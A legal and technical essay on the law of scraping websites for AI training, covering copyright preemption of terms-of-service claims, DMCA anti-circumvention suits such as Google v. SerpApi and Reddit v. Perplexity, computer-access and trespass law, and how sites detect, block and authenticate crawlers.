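Suppose the developer did agree. It may still argue that federal copyright law preempts the contract claim. There are two versions of this argument.

Section 301 of the Copyright Act expressly preempts a state-law claim if it concerns the kind of material copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. To avoid preemption, the claim must have an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. A claim that somebody copied an article lacks that element. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, held in *Grosso v. Miramax* (2004) that a claim that somebody broke a promise to pay for a film idea may have it.

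Courts disagree about whether to enforce a promise not to copy. *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the main authority for enforcing one. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling telephone listings from thousands of directories, and it sold them on disc, charging businesses more than consumers. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version, whose licence forbade commercial use, and resold the listings online. Copyright did not protect the listings, but the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states, enforced the licence. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who make it, so someone who found the disc on the street would owe ProCD nothing under the licence.

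*Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) applied similar reasoning to fair use. A software licence banned reverse engineering, which means taking a program apart to learn how it works. The Federal Circuit upheld a verdict for breach of contract, even though copyright law might have excused the copying. Judge Timothy Dyk dissented in part. He argued that a state could not abolish fair use by statute, so it should not be able to let copyright owners abolish it with a standard form that the buyer cannot negotiate.

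The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, did not own the copyright in them. It alleged that Google had breached its terms by displaying lyrics taken from its site, and it had hidden a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in the text to prove the copying. The court held that the contract claim was essentially a complaint about copying and that section 301 preempted it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Although the decision does not formally bind later panels, a web publisher suing in New York has to explain why its claim is different.

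The other version, conflict preemption, bars a state-law claim if enforcing it would interfere with the purposes of federal law, even if the claim has an extra element. Judge Alsup applied it in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* in May 2024, a year before he ruled on Anthropic's training in *Bartz*. X, formerly Twitter, had sued Bright Data for scraping public posts and selling them.

X's users own their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence, which does not include the right to stop others from copying. Alsup found that X was trying to get that right through its terms of service. Enforcing those terms would have let X block copying that a user was willing to allow, and charge for copying that was fair use. It would also have given X control over facts and other material that copyright does not protect. He dismissed these claims because they conflicted with the Copyright Act.

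X's claims about access, as distinct from copying, failed because X had not alleged that the scraping did its servers any real harm. In November 2024 Alsup let X amend the complaint to allege such harm. X could then try to recover for damage to its servers, but not for the value of the posts, because its claims over copying and selling them remained barred.

Klosek and Teremi call the May ruling promising and hope other courts will follow it. But it is only one trial judge's decision on a complaint, and its reasoning fits a platform better than a newspaper. The Times normally owns its articles, so a term that forbids copying them does not take away an author's right. The objection that such a term overrides fair use applies to both platforms and newspapers.

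### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic, filed in a California state court in June 2025, tests these arguments on AI training. Reddit sued for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition, but not for copyright infringement. It alleges that Anthropic breached Reddit's user agreement by scraping its forums to train Claude, and that Anthropic's bots accessed the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them.

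Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that Reddit wanted to avoid copyright claims because they are harder to prove (*Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*). They would be especially hard for Reddit to prove because its users own most of what Anthropic copied. Avoiding copyright also helps Reddit because fair use does not by itself excuse a breach of contract.

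In July 2025 Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's complaint was really about copying. Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court in March 2026. According to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026), she accepted that Reddit's content was probably the kind of material copyright covers, but found that each of the five claims had an extra element beyond copying. These elements were "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access", strain on Reddit's servers, promises to users about privacy, and false statements by Anthropic.

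When Thompson wrote that the user agreement binds Anthropic, she was relying on Reddit's allegations and deciding only which court should hear the case, as Rijo notes. Anthropic also had to overcome a rule that federal judges must send a case back to state court if they have any doubt about their jurisdiction. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) advised clients that preemption may not shield AI companies from such claims, though the state judge can take a different view.

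Anthropic asked him to in June 2026. It filed a demurrer, California's equivalent of a motion to dismiss, arguing that Reddit was asserting rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those in the Copyright Act, as MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026) reports. The phrase combines both kinds of preemption. Thompson's finding of an extra element answers the first half. It doesn't answer the second, which is Alsup's argument from *X Corp.*

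Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's point about privacy but gave no sign of how he would rule. In late September, Rijo wrote that Anthropic had still not had to answer the allegations on the merits.

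Kahn could easily treat the claims differently. The privacy claim is the furthest from copyright. If a user deletes an embarrassing post, Reddit has reasons to want every copy deleted, and those reasons are unrelated to who may reproduce the post. A trespass claim requires harm to the servers, which a copyright claim does not.

Unjust enrichment is the weakest claim. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim as preempted in the same December 2025 ruling, citing two California decisions on AI training that had also found state-law claims preempted. In August 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed Reddit's unjust-enrichment and unfair-competition claims against the AI search company Perplexity and the scraping firm SerpApi on the same ground, according to *Judge* (Mealey's, 2026). The judge let Reddit proceed with its claims that the companies evaded technical barriers.

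The contract claim is the hardest to predict, because Thompson's phrase "method and purpose" covers two kinds of restriction. A limit on method might cap how many pages a crawler can request per hour. Copyright law has no equivalent, so preemption is unlikely. A limit on purpose might allow people to read the posts but forbid training on them. That looks much more like a copyright owner's power to license one use and refuse another, and Reddit does not own the copyright in the posts. At the hearing before Thompson, Anthropic's lawyer agreed that the user agreement allows bots onto the site but forbids scraping. The dispute may therefore depend on what Anthropic did with the pages after its bots were allowed onto the site.

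### Whether private terms should override fair use

The best practical argument for enforcing terms is that enforceable terms let a site stay open. If Reddit can hold a company to a promise not to harvest a public forum, it has less reason to hide the forum behind a login. Similarly, without an enforceable ban on commercial use, ProCD might have had to charge consumers the higher price it charged businesses.

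Terms of service can also protect people who have little chance of protecting themselves. A Reddit user whose deleted posts end up in a training set may not know and is unlikely to sue, but the platform has server logs that can help it detect scraping and lawyers who can take legal action. AI developers are poorly placed to object to such terms in principle, since OpenAI and Anthropic both use their own terms to restrict customers from using their products to build competing models.

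However, Easterbrook's distinction between a contract and a right against the world weakens when a site claims that every visitor has agreed to its terms. The buyer in ProCD had at least bought something and seen the licence on his screen. If loading a page counts as agreement, a publisher can impose copyright-like restrictions, with no fair use exception and no expiry date, on nearly everyone who gets the text from its site. Readers cannot negotiate these terms. A historian who wants to run software over old forum posts would face the same ban as Anthropic, but with much less money to fight it.

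Publishers can recover only limited damages for breach of contract in practice, because they normally have to prove their losses. A copyright owner who registered a work in time can ask for statutory damages without proving a loss. Some platforms try to avoid having to prove loss by setting the damages in advance. X's terms now set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or collects in a day beyond its limit. A court might treat such a figure as a penalty and refuse to enforce it if it bears no reasonable relation to the harm.

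A workable compromise would distinguish between method and purpose. Courts could enforce terms about speed, server load and the handling of deleted posts, but refuse to enforce a ban on fair use that the other side had no chance to negotiate. Alsup's two rulings in *X Corp.* come close to this. Under this approach, if training is fair use, a newspaper that makes its articles free to read could no longer use its posted terms to keep them out of training sets. It would have to negotiate with developers individually or put up a barrier.

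## When getting past a barrier is unlawful

Section 1201 of the copyright statute forbids people to get past certain barriers, whether or not they have a contract with the site. A publisher that puts up a barrier may therefore not have to show that the scraper agreed to anything, as it would if it relied on its terms of service. Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), with pirated DVDs and software in mind, and website operators now use it against scrapers. In July 2026, two federal judges ruled eleven days apart on SearchGuard, the bot check that protects Google's search results. One dismissed the case, and the other let most of it continue.

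### Getting in and supplying the tools

Section 1201(a)(1) bans circumventing an access control, a technical measure that keeps people from reaching a copyrighted work. Section 1201(a)(2) bans supplying a product or service for doing this if its main purpose is circumvention, it has little other commercial use, or the supplier markets it for circumvention. Section 1201(b) bans tools for defeating copy controls, which let people reach a work but limit what they can do with it. For example, a copy control may let a reader open an e-book but not print it.

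Congress banned getting past an access control but not defeating a copy control. The U.S. Copyright Office explained in 1998 that copying may be fair use, so a person who defeats a copy control in order to copy may have done nothing wrong. In its view, however, fair use was no defence to gaining unauthorised access. This distinction matters to AI developers because most barriers on websites are access controls.

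Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt some users from the ban on circumventing access controls. One exemption lets researchers at non-profit universities unlock e-books and films for text and data mining if they meet certain conditions. No exemption covers commercial AI training.

### What a plaintiff has to show

A website operator that sues over circumvention has to establish five things:

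1. There is a technical measure. A login or a bot check is one. Judge Stein held that a robots.txt file does not qualify as an access control.
2. The measure "effectively controls access". This does not mean that it is hard to defeat. The statute asks whether, when the measure works normally, people have to supply some information or go through some process to reach the work.
3. The work behind it is under copyright. A lock on bare facts or on a nineteenth-century novel does not count.
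4. The measure operates with the copyright owner's authority.
5. The defendant circumvented it, which means avoiding, bypassing, removing, disabling or impairing it without the owner's authority.

A newspaper's subscriber login easily meets the first four requirements. The reader has to supply a password, the articles are under copyright, and the newspaper owns most of them and chose the login itself. The newspaper would then have to prove only circumvention.

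A bot check on pages that anyone may read is a harder case, because it may not control access. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, considered a printer that would not run unless its toner cartridge passed an electronic check. Anyone who owned the printer could read the software from its memory, so the court held that the check did not control access to it. The court reasoned that a lock on the back door does not control access to a house whose front door has no lock. Scrapers argue that, for the same reason, a bot check does not control access to a public website.

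Platforms also have difficulty relying on the owner's authority, because their users own most of the content. The difficulty is greater for a search engine, which does not own the content it shows and usually has not licensed it.

### Google v. SerpApi

SerpApi, a Texas company, sells Google's search results in bulk to businesses. In January 2025, Google launched SearchGuard, which sends a test when a request comes from a source Google does not recognise. An ordinary browser completes the test without the user noticing, but automated programs usually fail it. According to PPC Land, Google alleged that SearchGuard stopped SerpApi at first, and that SerpApi then disguised its requests as those of human users.

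Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 under the bans on circumventing access controls and on supplying tools for doing so. The statute sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so a plaintiff does not have to prove what it lost. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that SerpApi, whose revenue is a few million dollars a year, calculated minimum damages of $7.06 trillion from Google's count of SerpApi's requests. A court is unlikely to award that much, but the figure shows how badly a law written for copied discs fits a service that sends hundreds of millions of requests a day.

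Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal court for northern California, dismissed every claim on 20 July 2026, for two reasons. One was that SearchGuard does not control access to a copyrighted work when a page of results contains no copyrighted content. Google's own complaint described its results as a mixture. They are mostly links and text from around the web, often with a Knowledge Panel, an information box that "may contain some copyrighted content". She permanently dismissed the claims about pages without any.

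Google had not alleged facts showing that the owners of the pictures and text in its Knowledge Panels had authorised SearchGuard. It argued that its licences to display the material implied this authorisation, but it did not describe their terms. The judge gave Google 21 days to add the missing facts.

SerpApi lost most of its other arguments. The judge accepted that disguising automated requests as human ones could count as circumvention. She also held that a company can be liable for providing a circumvention service even if it does not sell that service.

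Google filed a new, narrower complaint on 10 August. It replaced the examples of Google Shopping and Google Maps with song lyrics, merchants' product pictures and user-generated content, according to Rijo (2026), in *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*. It listed four sources of permission: a contract with an unnamed licensing partner, another with an unnamed content provider, a licence from Reddit, and Google's own privacy policy.

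SerpApi (2026) challenged all four in its motion to dismiss. Google had not shown the judge any of the contracts or quoted the terms it relied on. One contract supposedly required Google to protect content against "unauthorized third-party access", which SerpApi said could mean just keeping hackers out of Google's internal servers. Another required Google to prevent third parties from downloading the content, and SerpApi replied that this did not prohibit viewing it. The privacy policy tells users what Google does with their personal data. SerpApi also pointed out that one of the two pictures in the complaint, a 1921 photograph of the baseball player Babe Ruth, is in the public domain.

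On 9 November, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the new complaint too. She found that none of the four sources showed the owners' authority, and called the allegations about the licensing partner "bare and conclusory". But she agreed with Google that an owner can give permission without a written contract. She gave Google until 30 November to try once more, or the case would end for good. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that Gonzalez Rogers did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

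To win, Google has to show that its results pages contain a good deal of other people's copyrighted work, which is awkward because it built those pages by copying much of the web without asking. Meredith Rose, a DMCA specialist at the non-profit Public Knowledge, said the company had talked itself "into a little bit of a corner".

### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit's case in New York concerns the same barrier. Perplexity, the AI search company, allegedly used SerpApi to collect snippets of Reddit posts from Google's results and drew on them to answer its users' questions. The dispute is therefore about retrieving content to answer questions rather than training on it. On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let Reddit's main section 1201 claims go forward against both companies.

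He found it plausible that at least some of the snippets were creative enough for copyright protection. SerpApi had argued that snippets are too short, but the rule against copyright in short phrases covers things like names and slogans, and these excerpts were several sentences long.

He also rejected the argument that a measure cannot control access if people can still read the page. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, he compared SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that opens a house to its residents but not to visitors. The comparison is imperfect because a face-recognition lock turns away particular people, while anyone at Perplexity could open the same results page in an ordinary browser. SearchGuard restricts how people reach the results, which limits how many they can collect.

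*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) better supports the judge's conclusion. The case concerned a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. The game's maker ran software that kept such programs out while letting human players in, and the Ninth Circuit held that this software controlled access to the live game. A scraper could answer that the players had paid for accounts, whereas Google's results are open to everyone.

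Engelmayer looked at two agreements when considering whether SearchGuard had the copyright owner's authority. Users grant Reddit certain rights over their posts, and Reddit's agreement with Google restricts what Google may do with those posts and requires it to protect them from unauthorised access. He held that the owner need not have approved SearchGuard specifically, as long as the owner broadly authorised measures to control access. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* suggests that businesses with clearly documented licences will be better placed to bring such claims.

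SerpApi faces a claim for supplying a tool, while Perplexity faces one for circumvention itself because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set up and ran the searches. An AI company that hires a scraping service therefore can't assume that only the service is responsible. A developer that only buys a finished dataset is less likely to be liable, since section 1201 does not ban using a copy that someone else obtained by circumvention.

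The judge dismissed the copy-control claim under section 1201(b) because SearchGuard has no effect on what people do with a page once they have it. He also rejected the unjust-enrichment and unfair-competition claims, reasoning that getting past a barrier did not make them different in kind from claims about copying. Judge Thompson had taken the opposite view of unjust enrichment four months earlier in *Reddit v. Anthropic*. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2026), she relied on the allegation that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards. Reddit's claim that SerpApi and Perplexity had conspired to circumvent SearchGuard survived in New York because an agreement to circumvent it went beyond copying.

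### Whether the two rulings conflict

| Issue | *Google v. SerpApi* (California) | *Reddit v. SerpApi* (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted work | Missing from many results; possible in Knowledge Panels | Plausible for at least some snippets |
| Owner's authority | Not shown in July or November | Plausible from Reddit's agreements with its users and Google |
| Circumvention | Adequately alleged | Adequately alleged against SerpApi and Perplexity |
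| Right to sue | Google may sue | Reddit may sue |
| Result | Dismissed twice, with leave to try again | Main section 1201 claims continue |

The July rulings are reasonably consistent. Google claimed protection for all its results, including those with nothing copyrighted in them, while Reddit sued over snippets of posts. Engelmayer himself distinguished the California ruling on the question of authority, because Google had said only that it had licences, whereas Reddit described what its agreement required.

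Gonzalez Rogers's November ruling is harder to reconcile with Engelmayer's. By then Google was relying on the same Reddit agreement and quoted Reddit's own description of it, but she found this insufficient. The difference may be that Engelmayer had Reddit's user agreement to rely on. Reddit does not own its users' posts, so it can pass on authority to block scrapers only if users gave it that authority, and SerpApi argued that Google had cited no agreement in which they did. The judges may also disagree about the law, since a broad permission to protect content satisfied Engelmayer and might not satisfy Gonzalez Rogers.

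Evidence could change both results, because both judges were ruling on pleadings. Neither found that SearchGuard is in fact a valid access control or that SerpApi circumvented it. Reddit may later lose on the point that defeated Google if the Reddit agreement turns out to contain little about protecting posts. If the agreement covers this extensively, showing it to the judge could have helped Google.

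A newspaper is in a simpler position than either company. If it runs its own bot check on articles by its staff, it does not need anyone else's permission, but for freelance work it should get the writer's permission in the contract.

### Whether fair use excuses getting past a barrier

Section 1201(a) does not mention infringement, and appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff has to show any link to it. If plaintiffs do have to show a link, fair use may matter a great deal. If not, a developer could be liable for getting past a barrier to train a model even if the training itself was lawful.

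The argument for requiring a link comes from *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004). Chamberlain made garage-door openers that ran on copyrighted software, and Skylink sold a universal remote control that worked with them. Customers who used the remote to open their own garages did not infringe Chamberlain's copyright. The Federal Circuit held that section 1201 covers only access reasonably related to the rights that copyright protects. Otherwise, it reasoned, a manufacturer could put one copyrighted sentence into a product, wrap it in trivial encryption and use the statute to shut out competitors. The court also cited section 1201(c), under which nothing in section 1201 affects defences to infringement, including fair use.

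The Ninth Circuit rejected this reading in *MDY*. It held that Congress meant to ban circumvention even when nobody infringes, and that the statute created a new right separate from the traditional rights of copyright owners. The statute's wording supports this holding, because the copy-control ban refers to the rights of a copyright owner and the access-control bans do not. Section 1201(c) preserves defences to infringement, but it does not clearly help the other side, because a claim for circumvention is not a claim for infringement.

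The *Chamberlain* court's worry is still reasonable. A single song lyric in a Knowledge Panel could legally bar scrapers from an otherwise ordinary results page. Gonzalez Rogers limited but did not remove this problem when she rejected claims over results with no copyrighted content.

Suppose an AI developer gets past a newspaper's bot check, copies the articles and trains a model on them. If training is fair use, a court that followed *Chamberlain* would probably find no link to infringement and dismiss the section 1201 claim. In the Ninth Circuit, the newspaper would not have to show that link, although the court in *MDY* did not decide whether a defendant could raise fair use as a separate defence. If training is not fair use, the developer could be liable in either court for both the copying and the circumvention.

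The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has not settled whether a section 1201 claim requires a link to copyright infringement. Its opinion in *Corley* leans towards the Ninth Circuit's view, since it described section 1201 as concerned with getting past digital walls and not with how people use the material afterwards. SerpApi argued in its March 2026 motion that Reddit's claims failed because they lacked this link. Engelmayer did not decide whether the link is required, because he thought Reddit had alleged enough of one anyway. He may have to decide if Perplexity later persuades the court that its answers are fair use.

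### Who has suffered an injury

Federal courts may hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a breach of a statute is not enough by itself. An injury that is not physical or financial counts only if it closely resembles a harm courts have traditionally recognised.

*The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims* (2026), by Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold, lawyers at Gibson Dunn, used this against section 1201 plaintiffs. It noted that the *MDY* court itself had said that preventing access was not historically a right of copyright owners. If so, unauthorised access may not resemble any traditional harm. The paper also cited *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a New York judge dismissed a section 1202 claim over the removal of copyright information because the publishers had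 not alleged any actual harm from it.

This argument works against a plaintiff that complains only of access, but most websites can allege another injury. Google cited the cost of answering billions of automated requests. Reddit said that the scraping had cost it a licence fee from Perplexity, since a company that can get the posts through SerpApi has less reason to pay for them. It also alleged harm to its reputation, because users who delete posts on subjects such as addiction or fertility may be less candid if those posts remain available elsewhere. Engelmayer accepted these injuries, along with harm to the copyrights in tens of thousands of posts and comments that Reddit had written itself.

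SerpApi also argued that only copyright owners may sue under section 1201. Both judges disagreed, because the statute gives a claim to "any person injured" by a violation. Engelmayer wrote that Reddit "epitomizes" the online marketplace for copyrighted works that Congress wanted to promote, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). Reddit could not sue for infringement of its users' posts, but it may be able to sue over circumvention of a barrier that protects them, with damages for each act.

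Authors Alliance objects that this result would give companies able to build sophisticated barriers control over public pages, while section 1201 would not help a small archive whose only defence is a posted request. It prefers contract and tort claims that require proof of actual harm. The objection has some merit, but a small site can hire another company to run a bot check.

### The Canadian suit against Anthropic

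News publishers have also brought circumvention claims outside the United States. Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press sued Anthropic in Ontario on 6 October 2026. According to The Canadian Press' *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026), which quotes the statement of claim, they allege copyright infringement, breach of their websites' terms and circumvention of measures that restrict copying. The Canadian Press is reporting on its own lawsuit, and the publishers have not proved any of these allegations in court.

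The same companies and the broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada brought similar claims against OpenAI in 2024. The Ontario court rejected OpenAI's argument that the court lacked jurisdiction, according to Lenczner Slaght (2025), the publishers' law firm. Canada has its own ban on circumvention, so the American dispute over infringement does not decide these cases. But the publishers have pleaded the same combination of claims an American newspaper might, and they could win on access even if they lose on copying.

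### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids obtaining information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by going beyond the access one has. It is mainly a criminal statute, but a company can sue under it if it has suffered a qualifying loss, usually of at least $5,000 within a year. Fair use is no defence to such a claim, which concerns access to the computer rather than copyright.

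The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, because it covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. The Court described the test as whether the gates are "up or down". The majority warned that the government's reading could make a criminal of an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy.

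A newspaper page that anyone can open has no gate in this sense. The Ninth Circuit reached that conclusion about public LinkedIn profiles in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ collected the profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop and tried to block it, so hiQ asked for a court order to keep its access. The court thought that accessing a page is "without authorization" only where people normally need permission, such as when a site requires a password. It also worried that LinkedIn could otherwise decide who may collect data that the company does not own and makes public.

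LinkedIn's technical systems for detecting and blocking bots did not change the court's view. A bot check on public pages could therefore support a claim under section 1201 but not under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the tests are worded differently. The test under section 1201 is whether a measure controls access to a work, while the test in *hiQ* is whether the public may visit the computer.

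A login requirement can affect whether scraping is unlawful. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company used Facebook members' accounts, with their permission, to collect data and send messages. The Ninth Circuit held that the company violated the Act by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. The *hiQ* court distinguished *Power Ventures* because the Facebook data was behind a password.

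| Pages on a newspaper's site | Section 1201 | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
|---|---|---|
| Open, with only a robots.txt file | Probably no claim | Probably no claim |
| Open to readers, with a bot check | Disputed | Probably no claim in the Ninth Circuit |
| Behind a login | Likely claim if somebody circumvents it | Likely claim if somebody enters without authorisation |

*hiQ* does not fully protect scrapers. The court was deciding whether hiQ deserved a temporary order, so it held only that the company had raised serious questions. Other appeals courts don't have to follow the decision, and the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* left open whether a barrier must be technical or can be a contract or policy. In November 2022 the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the company then accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

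### Trespass to servers

Trespass to chattels, a state-law claim that courts have extended to servers, does not require a barrier or a copyrighted work. In most states, though, the server's owner must show actual harm.

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), an early scraping case, a federal judge in California ordered a company that compared prices across auction sites to stop scraping eBay, even though its roughly 100,000 requests a day were a small share of eBay's traffic. He did so partly because he expected other scrapers to follow if he allowed it.

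The California Supreme Court then made trespass claims harder to win in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee had sent six rounds of critical emails to thousands of the company's staff. The emails annoyed Intel and took up employees' time, but they did not damage its computers or slow them down, so the court held that he had not trespassed. Under this rule, a publisher suing a crawler's operator for trespass has to prove harm to the server and can't recover the value of the articles taken.

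Large platforms find it difficult to prove that scraping harmed them. X, which Judge Alsup had allowed to amend its complaint against Bright Data, later lost at summary judgment because it could not show that the scraping had caused actual damage. Even if copyright law does not preempt Reddit's trespass claim against Anthropic, Reddit has to prove that the bots harmed its servers. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Bidder's Edge sent eBay about that many requests in a single day in 2000, and more than 100 million people now use Reddit daily. Reddit will probably need evidence of a much heavier load.

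Smaller sites can have better evidence of harm. Authors Alliance describes how, in December 2024, scrapers sent hundreds of queries at once to the University of North Carolina libraries' online catalogue, overwhelming it and shutting out the university's own users. Two months later, bots slowed the biodiversity database Discover Life almost to a halt. A court would easily find harm in either case. But if several crawlers arrive together, the library has to prove how much of the harm each one caused, and it can't sue an operator that it can't identify.

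## How sites block, identify and charge crawlers

A library that cannot identify the crawlers overloading its catalogue has nobody to sue, but it can still refuse their requests. While the fair-use cases continue, publishers can filter crawlers by name or network address, slow them down, test whether a visitor is human, demand a login or charge for each page.

Crawlers can put a heavy load on a site. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, recorded 40 days of traffic to 36 Duke University websites. Self-identified bots made about 42 per cent of the visits. The crawler for the Chinese search engine Yisou accounted for about half of the data these bots downloaded, so AI developers are not the only cause of the load.

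Most figures for the web as a whole come from companies such as Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots. *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (Rijo, 2026) cites the company's chief executive as saying that automated requests overtook human ones in May 2026. Cloudflare's figure for the third quarter is lower, at 35.5 per cent, but it probably covers different kinds of request.

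Non-profit sites have few ways to recover the expense of bulk downloading. Bernadette Meehan, who runs the Wikimedia Foundation, said it has "a literal dollar cost". Copyhype reports that human page views of the English Wikipedia were eight per cent lower in late 2025 than a year earlier.

### How often crawlers obey robots.txt

The easiest measure is still a request in robots.txt, though crawlers vary widely in how well they comply. Kim and colleagues tested this on one busy Duke site by posting four versions of the file for two weeks each. The first allowed nearly everything, the second asked for a 30-second pause between requests, the third limited most bots to one directory, and the fourth banned most bots. Average compliance was 62 per cent for the pause, 31 per cent for the single directory and 26 per cent for the ban. The figure for the pause overstates the effect of the request, because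 many bots already waited that long.

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) built two small websites that disallowed AI crawlers and monitored the sites for six months from September 2024. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven of them complied with the restriction.

| Crawler | Duke test: requests that obeyed the full ban | Two-site test |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 100% | Obeyed |
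| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 100% | Obeyed |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | 100% | Obeyed |
| Applebot (Apple) | 4% | Obeyed |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 20% | Did not visit |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 3% | Read the file and ignored it |

The results for Applebot conflict, possibly because the Duke file exempted eight search crawlers from the ban, while the two small sites exempted none. Some low scores may also come from impostors using a well-known crawler's name.

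Crawlers that fetch pages to answer a user's question complied with robots.txt less than the training crawlers did. Liu and colleagues asked apps in ChatGPT's store to open test pages and identified 23 third-party crawlers behind those apps. Twenty of them never fetched robots.txt. ChatGPT's own fetcher complied with the file in their tests, but OpenAI has since withdrawn its statement that the fetcher would do so.

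### Filtering by name, address and speed

A publisher that does not want to rely on goodwill can have its server check the name each crawler declares and return an error to unwanted ones. Liu and colleagues looked for such filters on the 10,000 most popular websites in October 2024. They visited each site as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, and found that 1,433 sites, or 14 per cent, blocked the Anthropic crawler names. Only 35 of those sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt, so a count based on robots.txt alone would miss many refusals.

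Filters that block crawlers by name don't burden human readers, but they fail as soon as a crawler uses a false name. A site that blocks a crawler used for both search and training, such as Googlebot, can also lose its place in search results.

A request's network address is harder to fake. OpenAI, Amazon and Apple publish the addresses their crawlers use, so a server can check whether a request labelled GPTBot really comes from OpenAI. A server can also block a troublesome address, but the crawler's operator can switch to a new one, and the block may then shut out the next person to use the old address. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts an August 2025 report by Cloudflare that Perplexity had used undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that refused its crawler. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in such findings.

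Rate limits cap how many pages one address can fetch in a given time. They protect the server better than the text. If a newspaper allows one page every 30 seconds, a crawler working from one address can fetch 2,880 pages a day and would need almost a year to copy an archive of a million articles. A crawler that spreads the work over a thousand addresses would finish in about eight hours. A strict limit can also block students at a university who all reach the site through one address.

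### Telling people from programs

In the Duke test, headless browsers, which software runs without a visible window, obeyed the full ban in about 1 per cent of their requests. They do not identify themselves as crawlers, so a site has to detect them some other way.

The oldest method is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Kim and colleagues point out that AI now solves these puzzles easily, while people still find them a nuisance. Other checks, such as Google's SearchGuard, run in the background, so most readers don't have to solve a puzzle. It is still unsettled whether such a check on an open page is an access control under section 1201.

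Some sites make each visitor's computer do a small calculation before they send the page. A reader barely notices the delay, although it is longer on an old phone. A crawler, however, has to repeat the calculation for every page. Other sites use a tarpit, which feeds a suspected crawler an endless supply of fake pages.

All of these checks can stop harmless visitors. When Liu and colleagues, academics studying how sites block crawlers, surveyed the 10,000 popular sites, 15 per cent refused their automated browser even though it gave the name of an ordinary one.

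### Signed requests

A publisher that wants to admit some crawlers and refuse the rest needs to know who is sending each request. Under a set of proposals called Web Bot Auth, a crawler's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key and publishes the other at a web address. The crawler signs each request with the private key, and the signature includes an expiry time. The server looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature.

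An impostor without OpenAI's private key could not sign as OpenAI. Signatures are a big improvement on names and addresses, and human readers never notice them. But a signature only identifies crawlers whose operators want to be identified. To keep out the others, a site still needs a bot check to find unsigned programs and refuse them. A student who writes a crawler for a thesis would also have to set up keys and, on sites that use Cloudflare's version, register with Cloudflare.

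### Logins and paywalls

A login stops anyone without an account, whether or not the site can tell that the visitor is a program. It also lets the publisher count the pages each account reads and close an account that reads ten thousand in a night. But readers have to spend time logging in, give an email address or pay for a subscription, and casual readers may leave instead.

A paywall protects only the publisher's own copy of an article. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took a large training dataset, removed every site that refused AI crawlers, and searched the rest for 50-word passages from The New York Times. The share of documents with such a passage fell by only about a quarter, from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent. Many of the remaining matches came from articles that other sites had republished.
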